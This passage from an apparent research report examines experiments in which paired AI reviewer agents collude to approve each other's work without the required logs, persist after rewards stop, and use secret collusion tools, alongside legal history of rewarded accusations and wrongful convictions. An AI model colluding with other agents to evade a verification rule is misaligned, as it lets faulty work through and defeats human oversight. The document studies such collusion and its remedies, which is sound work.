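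3. The messages can carry at most 1,000 characters per task, and the logs average 5,289. The agents can't send complete logs, so the rule always requires them to reject.
4. The pair earns points for every verdict that matches the truth about the work, whether or not the reviewer followed the rule.
5. The agents remember what happened and repeat the process, for ten tasks in all.

The reward conflicts with the rule because the agents usually do their tasks correctly. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) calculate the incentive in *PROVE*, where a correct verdict earns 10 points. If the other agent's work is right 87 percent of the time, accepting it without evidence earns 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it, as the rule requires, earns 1.3. An agent that follows the rule is therefore usually told that its verdict was wrong.

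Across ten models, both agents accepted each other's work without the logs in 66 percent of all rounds, and did so at least once in 93.6 percent of runs. Rzeczpospolita describes three ways this happened. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents openly agreed to accept each other's work in 90 percent of their runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent usually relaxed the rule and earned points, and the other then followed. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly reached the same decision without discussing it.

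Calling this collusion may make it sound more sinister than it was, because the agents faced a rule they couldn't satisfy and most of the work they approved was correct. When the researchers rewarded Gemini 3.7 Flash agents for acceptance instead of accuracy, their collusion fell from 72 percent to zero. These agents seem to have waived the rule only when they could see doing so as a way to judge the work correctly. But the rule exists to catch faulty work, and in a rerun by Luo and colleagues with Qwen3.6-27B, about one verdict in ten accepted faulty work.

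Punishing reviewers for approving faulty work doesn't easily fix this, because the penalty has to grow as the agents get better at their tasks. Suppose a reviewer gains 1 point for a correct verdict, loses 1 for rejecting good work, and loses 1 plus an extra penalty for approving faulty work. Luo and colleagues show that if 87 percent of the work is correct, the extra penalty must exceed about 11 points before a reviewer without evidence does better by rejecting than by approving. If 95 percent is correct, their formula puts the threshold at 36 points.

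Luo and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.6-27B with a reward based on the evidence. An agent lost a point for accepting work without the complete log, got nothing for rejecting work without it, and gained a point for a correct verdict after receiving it. The share of rounds in which both agents accepted without the complete logs fell from 65 percent to 1 percent, and the agents did their own tasks about as well as before. When the complete log did arrive, trained agents accepted the work as often as untrained agents did, so they hadn't just learned to reject everything. Paired with an untrained agent, a trained one accepted without the complete log in only 8.5 percent of its verdicts.

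This training works because software can check whether a reviewer received the log. The same approach could reward A for accusing B only when A supplies the relevant log entry, and penalise an accusation made without that entry even if it later proves true. The judge would hear fewer true accusations, but the reward would no longer depend on guessing who is guilty.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used the same kind of game with three models to examine what happens when an operator tries to stop collusion that has already begun. Removing the reward was not enough to stop the collusion. After a notice that points had stopped, both agents still accepted unchecked work in 56 percent of rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 100 percent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 97 percent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

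When one agent in a colluding pair was replaced and there was no reward, the newcomer always rejected unchecked work, but the remaining agent usually kept accepting it. With the reward, GPT-6-Luna pairs with one newcomer colluded within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. An operator that removes only one colluding agent may therefore leave another that helps restore the collusion.

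Once the reward had stopped, erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion, and so did letting the agents send complete logs. Agents that had been approving work without checking it then read the logs. Cahyono had planted faulty work, and they accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases.

The agents at DeepMind and the paired reviewers faced very different conditions.

| | DeepMind's agents | Paired reviewers |
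|---|---|---|
| Size of the group | 100 | 2 |
| What an agent could check | the complete proof | a short summary |
| Effect of rule-breaking on the others | fewer problems left to solve | more points for both |
| Result | about a quarter took action against it | nearly every pair joined in |

The experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why their results diverged. Cahyono's repaired game suggests that access to the evidence matters a lot, since the same agents behaved properly once they could read the logs. The reviewers also could only give a verdict on each other's work and had no outside body to complain to.

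### The dispute over AI checks and balances

These experiments bear on a long-running disagreement about whether people can rely on AI systems to police one another. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, included among his reasons for optimism AI checks and balances, in which developers use some AI systems to criticise and supervise others. A system that wanted to deceive people would then also have to deceive other systems about as capable as itself. Karnofsky acknowledged that the systems might collude.

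The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that developers can make it difficult for AI systems to collude. Colluders need every system that could expose them to stay silent, which is harder to arrange when there are many systems and they differ from one another. Developers can also give the systems opposing tasks, limit their memories and restrict their communication.

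Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect sufficiently capable AIs to collude anyway. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that very intelligent systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, and that a group of them would probably behave like a single agent. If so, preventing them from communicating wouldn't stop them from colluding, and they might gain more by acting together than from a reward for informing on each other.

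Cahyono's results support Drexler's point about memory, since agents without a shared past stopped colluding. They are less encouraging about variety, because with the reward in place, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs when the newcomer was a different model from its partner. Competition isn't a complete safeguard either, since two agents in a contest among several can gain by joining forces against the rest. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in two competitive or partly competitive games a way to collude secretly, and told them it was unfair and harmed others. The agents still used it when it gave them an advantage.

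The evidence is mixed on whether agents that share a model act as one. DeepMind's 100 agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet some cheated and others tried to stop them. But the Claude Opus 4.6 reviewers mostly broke the rules in the same way without agreeing to. Collusion can evidently begin well below the level of intelligence that Yudkowsky has in mind. Luo and colleagues recount that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another also coordinated the attack on Hugging Face.

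People who monitor agents could also overestimate collusion if they read only the agents' messages, because agents may discuss a plan without carrying it out. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) therefore look for actions that serve a hidden coalition and measure the harm to the group's task. Liu, Chen and colleagues' deposit scheme for robots tests accusations of collusion in a similar way.

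Much of the dispute is about whether the agents would decide independently. Suppose 100 agents know of a plot and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 63 percent. If they all reason alike and reach the same decision, the chance is only 1 percent. Drexler's proposals are meant to keep the agents' decisions independent, while Yudkowsky expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to reach the same decision.

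Independence would also make a false report more likely, as when a prosecutor questions many possible witnesses. If each of the 100 agents had a 1 percent chance of inventing a plot, the operator would be just as likely to receive a report when no plot existed as when one did.

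## Wrongful convictions and reward schemes in the legal record

Participants in the laboratory experiments risked almost nothing by making a false accusation and often gained little. In criminal cases, the accuser has sometimes been the culprit, facing a long prison term or execution. Court records show that such accusers have put innocent people on death row, in some cases while going free themselves. But nobody can tell from these records how often rewarded accusations are false.

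### What the exoneration counts include

The National Registry of Exonerations collects American cases since 1989 in which the authorities cleared a convicted person after new evidence of innocence appeared. It held 3,711 cases in July 2025. Perjury or false accusation played a part in 2,456 exonerations, or 64.7 percent, according to *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*, which gives the newest overall figure. The registry's *2024 Annual Report* gives a share of 72 percent for that year.

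These figures cover far more than suspects who blame each other. The National Registry of Exonerations' *Interpreting Registry Data* defines perjury or false accusation as a false statement that incriminated the exoneree, was made by someone else, and was perjury or would have been if made under oath. The category can include a child who invents abuse because relatives press for it, a police officer who lies, a prisoner who makes up a confession by the defendant, and a murderer who names somebody else. Only the murderer resembles a guilty agent A that blames agent B for the deleted test file.

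Some accusers also say what officials want to hear. *April 29; National Registry* (Levy, 2026) quotes the Registry's report on 2025, which found that officials had tampered with witnesses in 42 cases. The year's total was 97 cases when the report appeared, according to The Charles Smith Blog's *April 14* (2026), and will probably rise as more come to light. The Registry's definition of tampering includes misconduct in interrogating a suspect who then confessed and implicated the exoneree. Such a suspect may have accused someone mainly to end the interrogation.

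A jailhouse informant is a prisoner who reports that the exoneree confessed while they were locked up together. The latest count for the whole Registry is from March 2015. By then, such informants had featured in 119 of 1,567 exonerations, or 8 percent, according to Wrongful Convictions Blog's *New Research Elevates Concerns over Snitch Testimony* (2015). The share was 15 percent in murder cases and 23 percent in death-penalty cases. These informants often hope for a shorter sentence, usually for a crime other than the one the exoneree was convicted of.

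The National Registry of Exonerations' *Exonerations in the U.S., 1989-2012* (2012) has the best breakdown of cases in which suspects shifted blame. It covers 873 cases. In 231 of them, a witness lied about seeing the exoneree commit a crime that someone else had committed. In 105 of those, the witness claimed to be an accomplice. The Registry also found 112 people whose convictions rested at least partly on a false confession by someone who claimed to have committed the crime with them. The two groups probably overlap, so adding them would count some cases twice.

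Other researchers have looked only at cases in which DNA testing cleared the convicted person. In *Judging Innocence*, the law professor Brandon Garrett listed informants among the leading sources of evidence against such people. Heath, Stein and colleagues (2023) report in *Sometimes the Snitch Recants* that he later found informants in 52 of 250 such cases. Jailhouse informants appeared in 28, alleged accomplices in 23 and other cooperating witnesses in 15, with some cases involving more than one kind.

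*The Snitch System* (2004), a report by Northwestern University's Center on Wrongful Convictions, gives the highest share. It covers 111 people whom American courts had sentenced to death since the 1970s and later cleared. It attributes 51 of these convictions, or 45.9 percent, at least partly to witnesses with an incentive to lie, though its table lists 50. This share is about twice the Registry's 23 percent for death-penalty cases, mainly because the Center counted killers, accomplices and paid witnesses as well as jailhouse informants.

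| Who made the false accusation | Cases examined | Share of cases | Was the accuser a suspect in the same crime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone other than the exoneree | all exonerations since 1989 | 64.7% | sometimes |
| Jailhouse informant | 1,567 exonerations to March 2015 | 8% | usually not |
| Claimed accomplice who knowingly named the wrong person | 873 exonerations to 2012 | 12% | yes |
| Actual or possible co-defendant who falsely confessed | 873 exonerations to 2012 | 13% | yes, but some were innocent |
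| Alleged accomplice | 250 DNA exonerations | 9% | yes |
| Any witness with an incentive to lie | 111 death-row exonerations | 46% | in some cases |

Suspects account for roughly one exoneration in eight or ten where researchers have counted them separately. The true share is probably higher, because a culprit can also pose as a bystander. In 1998 a Minneapolis court convicted Sherman Townsend of burglary after a man in the neighbourhood told police he was certain he had seen Townsend running from the house. According to the Registry's account, which Levy quotes, Townsend later met the witness in prison, and the man said he had committed the burglary himself and named Townsend to confuse the police. The witness had never claimed to be an accomplice, so a count of accomplices would not include him.

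### Guilty suspects who named someone else

In 1976, police in Texas arrested David Harris over the murder of Robert Wood, a Dallas patrolman. Harris blamed Randall Dale Adams, a passing acquaintance he had spent most of that day with. In a partial confession, he said that he had stolen the car the shot came from, had been present at the murder and had driven Adams away. A court sentenced Adams to death on this testimony and that of three uninvolved witnesses who also identified him, and prosecutors dropped all charges against Harris. Adams was cleared only in 1989. By then Harris, the real killer, had received a death sentence for another murder, committed in 1985.

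Admitting to theft and to being at the scene may have made Harris more believable, since people don't usually volunteer such things. But he suffered no consequences for the admissions in the end, and they explained how he knew so much about the crime. Agent A could do the same by admitting that it saw the deletion and failed to report it.

In the case of Joseph Burrows, which the Center describes, the evidence against the accuser was much stronger. In 1988 someone killed William Dulan, an 88-year-old retired farmer in Illinois. Hours after his body was found, police arrested Gayle Potter for trying to cash a cheque in his name. She had the murder weapon and a gash on her head, and blood consistent with hers was at the scene. She then implicated Burrows and his friend Ralph Frye, who had a mild intellectual disability. No physical evidence connected either man to the crime, and four witnesses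 placed Burrows 60 miles away.

After a long interrogation, however, Frye supported Potter's story. Burrows received a death sentence and Potter 30 years. Both accusers later recanted, and Potter admitted under oath that she had acted alone. Frye's statement added little to Potter's, though it had looked like corroboration, because he was a suspect and police had questioned him about her story before he confirmed it.

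The Center's list describes the accuser as an actual killer in nine cases. In a tenth, tapes that the jury never heard showed that the accuser had committed the crime alone. One of the nine is doubtful, that of Walter McMillian, an Alabama man who spent six years on death row. The Center says the real killer accused him. But according to the Registry's 2012 report, the accuser, Ralph Myers, was under arrest over a different killing, at first denied knowing anything, and gave in to police pressure. Without that case, killers shifted the blame in about nine of the 51 convictions, or 18 percent.

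Others lied to protect someone close to them. Debra Caraway's testimony sent Steven Smith to death row for a shooting outside a Chicago tavern, and the jury never learned that her boyfriend was in custody as the main suspect when she accused Smith. A 16-year-old girl who incriminated Aaron Patterson later said she had been protecting her cousin. A judge who asks only whether a witness is a suspect would miss the motive in both cases. With AI agents, the judge might also need to ask whether the accuser has been working with another agent that has something to hide.

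The Registry found knowing misidentifications of this kind in 44 percent of homicide exonerations, compared with 9 percent for robbery and 8 percent for sexual assault. Its explanation is that murderers have more to fear than robbers, and so more reason to frame somebody, and that police who are desperate for leads offer bigger rewards. This agrees with the break-even formula, in which a larger gain from lying requires a higher chance of exposure to deter it. But the crimes also differ in who can testify. Robbery and rape victims usually survive to identify someone, and their mistakes account for most of the errors in those cases. Murder victims can't testify, so their cases depend more on other witnesses.

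### Innocent suspects who accused each other

A person who falsely accuses someone else of a crime may also be innocent of it. Christopher Ochoa confessed to a rape and murder in Austin, Texas, after being threatened with execution if he did not cooperate, and he implicated his friend Richard Danziger. Neither man was involved. In 1996 another man wrote to the authorities and confessed to the crime, but DNA testing did not clear Ochoa and Danziger until 2002.

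Heath and colleagues describe a Montana case that began with a prisoner who hoped to collect a reward for information about the 1994 killing of Donna Meagher. He told investigators that his son-in-law, Freddie Joe Lawrence, had admitted committing the crime with a man named Paul Jenkins. Lawrence denied his own part but implicated Jenkins, and asked in return for a transfer to another jail. He retracted the accusation after he was moved, but the police kept pursuing it. They interviewed Jenkins's wife, who had dementia and an IQ of 70, for eight hours, and she gave a detailed account of a crime that she, her husband and a man in their care had supposedly committed.

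Jenkins and Lawrence each received a 100-year prison sentence. In 2017, DNA from the scene matched another man, David Nelson, whose nephew had told the authorities in 1998 that Nelson had confessed. Jenkins and Lawrence had spent 24 years in prison.

This case matches the fourth row of the table of possible truths about the deleted file, in which neither suspect did it. Lawrence's accusation was false even though he had no crime of his own to hide and asked only for a different jail. Investigators had statements against Jenkins from three people, which would have made the case look strong to anyone counting accusers, but all three statements were wrong.

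### Claims that somebody could have checked

Some of these accusations did not hold up when people checked them against records. Debra Reinbolt claimed she had watched Randy Steidl and another man stab a newlywed couple in Illinois in 1986 and set fire to their house. She identified a knife as the murder weapon and said a lamp had broken during the attack. But the knife's blade was too short to have made the wounds, firefighters had broken the lamp after putting out the fire, and time-sheets from the hospital where Reinbolt worked showed she was there during the crime. Steidl spent 17 years in prison before his release in 2004.

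The claims about the knife and the lamp could be checked, but the evidence didn't help until somebody looked for it and brought it to court. An honest debater with a strong motive to search might have found the time-sheets much sooner, which is the best argument for giving an accused agent access to the logs and time to use them.

The accuser's reward is often harder to check. In an analysis of trial transcripts from DNA exonerations by Neuschatz and others, cited by Heath and colleagues, lawyers asked most of the informants whether they were getting anything for their testimony, but only 12.5 percent said they were. Many of the rest may have been technically truthful, because prosecutors often promise nothing before the trial and reward the witness afterwards. The mock jurors who discounted a rewarded witness knew about the reward, which jurors in a real trial may not. Lawyers also never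 asked 69 percent of the prosecution's informants whether they had testified in other cases.

### Rewards for convictions in eighteenth-century England

In the cases so far, officials mostly negotiated rewards one witness at a time, but eighteenth-century England published fixed rewards. Anyone who secured the conviction of a highway robber could claim £40 under an act of Parliament, and for much of the period a royal proclamation added £100 for robberies in and around London. An accomplice could also escape prosecution by testifying against the others. Men known as thief-takers made a living from the rewards, since there was no professional police force.

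The payment depended only on a conviction, so an honest witness who left the jury in doubt earned nothing, and accusers could collect even if no robbery had taken place. The Center describes the case of Joshua Kidden, who was convicted in 1754 of robbing Mary Jones on the highway. One member of a gang had planted a coin on him, another seized him, and Jones, who also belonged to the gang, identified the coin as hers. The gang collected £140 and Kidden was hanged. The thief-takers were exposed later that year, which caused a public scandal.

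The coin matters because it was physical evidence. Milgrom and Roberts's result about interested parties assumes they can hide evidence but not forge it, and forging it cost the gang only a coin.

Immunity for accomplices led to a different problem, a race to accuse first. Charles Cane gave evidence that sent two men to their deaths in 1755. A few months later another informer gave evidence against him, and he was hanged in 1756. Cane's accusations may well have been true, but the race gives guilty people the same reason to accuse someone whether or not that person was involved.

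The legal historian John Langbein, in *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial* (2003), argues that these rewards helped to create the modern adversarial trial. People accused of felonies in England had generally had to defend themselves without a lawyer. In the 1730s, judges began to let defence lawyers cross-examine the prosecution's witnesses. Langbein thinks they did so partly because they no longer trusted witnesses who could collect a reward or avoid hanging by testifying, and partly because prosecutors had begun to use lawyers. This change began after earlier scandals of the same kind, some twenty years before Kidden's death, but did not prevent it.

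On this account, adversarial questioning was a remedy for accusers with a stake in the verdict. Langbein argues, however, that it turned the trial into a contest between lawyers whose job was to win, with nobody responsible for finding the truth. Judges also developed rules about accomplice testimony, and courts still use them as safeguards.

### The supergrass trials in Northern Ireland

In the early 1980s, police in Northern Ireland relied heavily on supergrasses, members of paramilitary groups who each testified against many former associates at once in return for immunity or a shorter sentence, and usually a new identity. A judge sitting without a jury heard these cases and could convict on the word of one accomplice.

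In 1983 a judge jailed 22 people in a trial that depended mainly on the testimony of Christopher Black, a member of the Irish Republican Army who had become an informer, or "supergrass", and received immunity. The appeal court overturned 18 of the convictions in 1986. Most of the other convictions based only on a supergrass's testimony also failed on appeal, and the authorities largely stopped using supergrasses.

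These reversals are weaker evidence of false accusation than the DNA cases, because the appeal judges found the testimony unsafe to rely on but did not find the defendants innocent. Some of those released may have done what the supergrass said, and the trials left no way to tell which.

An accomplice's testimony is hard to judge partly because the accomplice knows about the crime. A supergrass could describe a real shooting accurately but add one man who wasn't there, and the accurate details would make the false one more convincing. Similarly, if agent A helped to delete the test file, it can give the exact time and command but falsely say that agent B ran it. A log that confirmed the time and command would not be evidence that B was involved.

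### Why the records give no error rate

The Registry's figure of 72 percent for 2024 is the share of wrongful convictions discovered that year that involved a false accusation. It doesn't measure how often accusations are false, because the Registry doesn't collect correct convictions, and a great many of those involve true accusations.

If prosecutors used rewarded accomplices in 10,000 trials and courts later found that 100 of those witnesses had accused an innocent person, the known error rate would be 1 percent. If only one false accusation in ten were discovered, the real rate would be 10 percent. For actual courts, no one knows the number of such trials or the share of errors discovered. A likelihood ratio would also require knowing how often accomplices stay silent, which leaves even less trace.

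The share of wrongful convictions that are discovered varies widely by place. The crime laboratory in Dallas keeps all the biological samples it tests, while most American laboratories destroy them or return them to the police. Dallas had 36 exonerations by 2012, 21 of them through DNA testing. In California, Santa Clara County had ten exonerations, while neighbouring Alameda County, with 1.5 million people, had none. The Registry thinks it very likely that a local innocence project explains some of the difference. A platform that keeps poor logs would similarly uncover few false accusations by its agents, so it might look safer than one that keeps good logs.

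Wrongful convictions can also take years or decades to surface. ProPublica's *30 Years of Jailhouse Snitch Scandals* lists fewer wrongful murder convictions involving jailhouse informants since 2010 than in earlier decades, and attributes the difference to this delay.

Guilty pleas hide other errors. Only 8 percent of the people in the 2012 report had pleaded guilty, although pleas produce about 95 percent of American felony convictions. Someone who accepts a short sentence has little reason to spend years proving their innocence, and courts are reluctant to hear such claims. If an innocent suspect pleads guilty and falsely accuses someone else as part of the deal, both errors may go undiscovered.

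A lie may go unnoticed even after a conviction is known to be wrongful. Cathleen Crowell, a teenager near Chicago, invented a rape in 1977 and picked Gary Dotson from photographs. The Registry counts this as a fabricated crime because she admitted the lie eight years later. Without that admission, researchers would have recorded an honest mistake. *European exonerations* describes the opposite possibility, in which a witness sincerely remembers something that never happened, often after suggestive questioning.

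For these reasons the Registry treats many of its totals as undercounts. But the cases it knows about are disproportionately murders and death sentences, which attract lawyers and journalists and give an accuser the most to gain. A share calculated from them could exaggerate how often suspects blame innocent people in ordinary cases, even though the Registry's count of such accusations is too low.

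Court records involve real sentences, but nobody knows what all the witnesses had seen. In their laboratory experiment, Robertson and Winkelman knew which participants had heard a confession, so they could calculate a likelihood ratio, but nobody in the experiment faced a real sentence.

### What rewarded testimony has achieved

Prosecutors who offer leniency argue that some crimes can't be solved without it. In a criminal organisation, the people who know most about a murder are usually those who helped commit it. The Appeal's *The Shadowy World of Jailhouse Informants* is mostly critical, but it accepts that the FBI's mafia informants, some of them murderers, helped dismantle organised crime. It also credits cooperating defendants with the conviction of Kenneth Lay, the head of the energy company Enron.

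Individual cases, whether successes or failures, are a poor measure of how often the method works. In *Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime* (2014), the economists Acconcia, Immordino, Piccolo and Rey studied whether a programme introduced in Italy in 1991 affected crime itself. The programme offered lighter sentences and protection to members of criminal organisations who testified against the others. In their model, the offer makes prosecution easier and weakens the organisation, because a boss can trust his subordinates less. They compared Italian data from before and after the programme's introduction and found that it appeared to have strengthened both prosecution and deterrence.

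The comparison can't fully separate the programme's effect from the effects of other changes in Italy at the time. The state also created new bodies to fight the mafia, and it cracked down after the mafia murdered two leading anti-mafia magistrates, Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, in 1992. The result is still evidence that Kobayashi's purely theoretical argument for leniency can hold in practice.

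The Italian study measures crime and prosecution, not how many of the people these witnesses named were innocent. A programme could reduce organised crime and still convict innocent people, provided enough of the accusations were true. An operator of AI agents might accept a similar tradeoff if it mainly wanted fewer deleted files. The tradeoff would be a poor one if the operator also used the accusations to decide which agents to retrain, because each false accusation would change an innocent agent and leave the guilty one as it was.

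## How courts handle defendants who blame each other

A suspect who incriminates somebody else may be telling the truth or may be lying to get a lighter sentence. Courts have tried to deal with this mainly by limiting what a judge or jury hears and by asking for more than the accuser's word to convict. Few of their rules reduce the accuser's incentive to lie.

Many of the American rules come from the Confrontation Clause in the Constitution's Sixth Amendment, which gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them, in practice by cross-examining them. The right is hard to honour when the accuser is also on trial, because nobody can force a defendant to testify.

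### Confessions that name a co-defendant

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruton v. United States* (1968) concerned George Bruton and William Evans, who stood trial together for an armed postal robbery. Evans didn't testify, but a postal inspector told the jury that Evans had confessed to committing the robbery with Bruton. The jury could use the confession only against Evans, because against Bruton it was hearsay, an out-of-court statement that nobody could test by questioning the speaker. The trial judge told the jurors to ignore it when deciding whether Bruton was guilty, and they convicted both men.

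The Court reversed Bruton's conviction because it saw a substantial risk that the jurors had used Evans's confession against Bruton anyway. A juror who believes Evans's account that the two men committed the robbery together can hardly ignore it when judging Bruton. An appeal court had already thrown out Evans's own conviction because the police obtained his first confession without warning him of his rights, and he was acquitted at a retrial, so for a time only Bruton's conviction stood.

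Justice Byron White dissented. He agreed that a suspect has a strong motive to blame others, but thought this made the judge's instruction easier to follow, since jurors can understand why such an accusation is unreliable. The majority conceded that nobody could tell whether Bruton's jury had followed the instruction. The mock-jury experiments give the majority some support, because an informant's testimony changed how people interpreted unrelated handwriting samples. That support is only indirect, since the jurors in that experiment were free to use the testimony.

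The *Bruton* rule makes an accusation in a defendant's confession less useful to prosecutors unless the accuser repeats it on the witness stand, but it doesn't remove the accuser's motive. If the accuser doesn't testify, prosecutors have to drop the confession, hold separate trials, use a separate jury for each defendant, or edit the confession. In 1998 the Supreme Court rejected an edited version in which the word "deleted" replaced the co-defendant's name.

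In *Samia v. United States* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to allow a less obvious edit to a defendant's confession. Carl Stillwell had told federal agents that he was driving a van when Adam Samia shot Catherine Lee inside it. At the joint trial, an agent repeated the confession but called Samia "the other person". The Court allowed this because the trial judge had told the jurors to use the confession only against Stillwell.

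Dissenting in *Samia*, Justice Elena Kagan imagined John and Mary on trial together for robbing Bill, after John had confessed that "Mary and I" did it. Prosecutors may not read Mary's name to the jury or replace it with "deleted". After *Samia*, they may replace it with "a woman", even though Mary is sitting beside John in court. The majority feared that a stricter rule would force prosecutors to choose between useful confessions and joint trials. It also noted that removing the other person entirely from Stillwell's confession would have placed him alone in the van with the victim, making him look like the killer.

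SCOTUSblog expected the ruling to make trials easier for prosecutors and judges. A law-review comment, *You Should See "The Other Person"*, argues that it fails to protect defendants. The older rule still applies when a confession names somebody. In 2025, Criminal Legal News reported that a federal appeals court had ruled for a prisoner whose trial judge had read into the record the charges his alleged accomplice had pleaded guilty to.

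If an operator suspects only two agents, replacing agent B's name with "another agent" in agent A's confession would not help, because the phrase could only mean B. The operator could instead run two copies of an AI judge and show the confession only to the copy that decides about A. The copy that decides about B would then not have to ignore the confession. A court can do this only by using two juries.

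### Separate trials for defendants who accuse each other

Defendants who accuse each other often ask for separate trials. In *Zafiro et al. v. United States* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1993), agents followed two men, Garcia and Soto, as they carried a box containing 55 pounds of cocaine to Gloria Zafiro's apartment. The agents found more drugs there in a suitcase. Soto said he knew nothing of the drugs and had only given Garcia a box, while Garcia's lawyer said the box was Soto's. Zafiro said she was storing the suitcase for her boyfriend, Martinez, whose lawyer said he was just visiting. The jury convicted all four.

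On appeal, the defendants argued that a jury faced with two people who accuse each other will either decide that both are lying and convict both, or assume that one of them must be guilty and stop asking whether the prosecution has proved it. The Court refused to make separate trials automatic. It said a judge should order them only if there is a serious risk that a joint trial would compromise a specific right or prevent a reliable verdict. In this case the prosecution had offered sufficient evidence against all four, and the judge had told the jurors to consider each defendant separately.

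The outcome can't show whether the defendants' fear was justified, because jurors could have convicted all four after weighing the evidence carefully or through carelessness, even if some were innocent. In a separate opinion in *Zafiro v. United States*, Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that no rule should automatically require separate trials, but he objected to announcing a preference for joint ones.

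A joint trial lets each defendant answer the other. In separate trials, each can blame the other, who isn't there to respond, and a different jury hears each case. The juries might acquit both of a crime that one of them certainly committed, or convict both of a crime that only one could have committed. Defendants tried separately also jockey over who goes first, as Justice White observed in *Bruton*, and the *Samia* majority noted that those who go last have already seen the prosecution's case.

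A criminal jury can convict both defendants or neither. But Barnes and colleagues tell the judge in their debate rules that exactly one side is making true claims, which would push the judge to make the same assumption Zafiro's co-defendants feared from a jury.

### Remarks that hurt the speaker

People seldom admit to crimes they didn't commit, so American federal courts make an exception to the ban on hearsay for some statements against the speaker's own interest. The rule, which Lewis & Clark Law School reproduces in a class reading, covers statements that a reasonable person would make only if they believed them to be true. In criminal cases, other circumstances must also clearly indicate that the statement is trustworthy.

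The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) dealt with a confession that incriminated both the man who made it and another man. A deputy sheriff had stopped Reginald Harris in a rented car with 19 kilograms of cocaine in the trunk. Harris said the cocaine belonged to Fredel Williamson and that he was supposed to leave it in a certain dumpster. When an agent began to arrange a delivery under police control, Harris admitted that he had made up the dumpster story. He then said Williamson had been driving ahead of him and had seen the police search the car. Harris later refused to testify, even with immunity, so the agent told the jury what Harris had said.

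In Williamson v. United States, the Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only remarks that incriminate the speaker on their own. A false accusation doesn't become more believable because it sits next to a damaging admission, and a skilled liar will put it there on purpose. The real killer in the Randall Dale Adams case did something similar when he admitted stealing the car and blamed Adams for the murder. The Court sent Williamson's case back so that a lower court could examine, one by one, the remarks of Harris, the man who had accused him.

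Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought some of Harris's statements would qualify as being against his own interest. By saying he knew about the cocaine, Harris gave up his only possible defence. But naming Williamson could have helped him, since minor members of a conspiracy often get shorter sentences, especially if they help to catch the leaders. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and three colleagues would have excluded everything Harris said, because the police had caught him with the drugs and his admissions added little to the evidence against him. Justice Anthony Kennedy and two others thought the majority's reading was too narrow.

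Sorting the remarks takes judgement, because a neutral sentence can be incriminating in context. For example, "Sam and I went to Joe's house" is incriminating if it links the speaker to a conspiracy between Sam and Joe.

### Stories that agree about the crime but not the blame

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lee v. Illinois* (1986) shows why two matching confessions can be less informative than they look. Millie Lee and her boyfriend, Edwin Thomas, each confessed after Lee's aunt and the aunt's friend were killed. Both described the same quarrel and the same two stabbings. But Thomas said the couple had planned to kill the aunt, and that Lee had called the friend into the kitchen so he could attack her. Lee described no plan. She said Thomas snapped and stabbed the friend, and that she stabbed her aunt after the aunt swung a knife at her.

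A judge tried Lee and Thomas together without a jury. Their lawyers had withdrawn their request for separate trials because they expected him to consider the evidence against each defendant separately, and he promised to do so. He then relied on Thomas's confession to reject Lee's account. The prosecutor had also attributed to Lee an exchange that appeared only in Thomas's confession. Justice White, who had trusted jurors to keep such evidence separate, joined the five-to-four majority in Lee's favour.

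Illinois argued that Thomas's confession was reliable because much of it matched Lee's. The majority replied that the danger of such a confession is its "selective reliability", since a suspect can be accurate about everything except what the other person did. If both suspects knew the matching details from being there, their agreement on those details doesn't support the ones they dispute. Thomas had also confessed only after learning that Lee had implicated him, so he may have wanted to spread the blame or get even. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, saw none of the usual attempts to shift blame, because Thomas had thoroughly incriminated himself.

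*Lilly v. Virginia*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1999, arose from a string of robberies in 1995 by Benjamin Lilly, his brother Mark and Mark's roommate, Gary Barker. They abducted a man, and one of them shot him. The police questioned the three separately and warned Mark that his brother might drag him into a life sentence unless he broke "family ties". Mark and Barker each said that Benjamin was the killer. Mark refused to testify at Benjamin's trial, so the prosecution used recordings of his interviews, and Benjamin received a death sentence.

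Two suspects accusing the same person is weaker evidence than it may seem, because each had the same reason to name somebody else. If three suspects each blame one of the other two at random, there is a 75 percent chance that two of them will name the same person. Their agreement is informative only if it goes beyond the name, for instance to a detail that neither could have guessed or learned from the police.

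The Court held that admitting Mark's untested accusation had violated Benjamin's rights. Four justices also rejected Virginia's argument that other evidence supported parts of what Mark said, reasoning that a statement can be admitted without cross-examination only if it is trustworthy in itself. They added that the lack of any police promise to Mark did not make his statement trustworthy enough, because a suspect can work out for himself that blaming his companions may help him.

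### From reliability to cross-examination

In *Lee* and *Lilly*, the Supreme Court applied a 1980 test that let courts admit an untested accusation if it seemed reliable enough. The Court replaced that test in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004). Under *Crawford*, according to UNC's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, prosecutors can't use an out-of-court "testimonial" statement unless the speaker is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine the speaker. A confession to the police is testimonial, so a judge can no longer admit it just because it seems reliable.

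Under the old test, courts had admitted many accusations. In *Crawford* the Court cited a study by Roger Kirst, who found that after *Lilly*, appeals courts had admitted accomplices' statements to the authorities in 25 of 70 cases.

Of these rules, cross-examination probably changes the accuser's incentives most. A witness who lies under oath risks a penalty for perjury, which adds to the loss L in the earlier break-even formula, and hostile questions raise q, the chance of exposure. Mock jurors convicted less often when the defence showed that an informant had contradicted himself. But cross-examination did little to help jurors judge scientific evidence, and it can't expose a lie if the questioner knows nothing that contradicts it.

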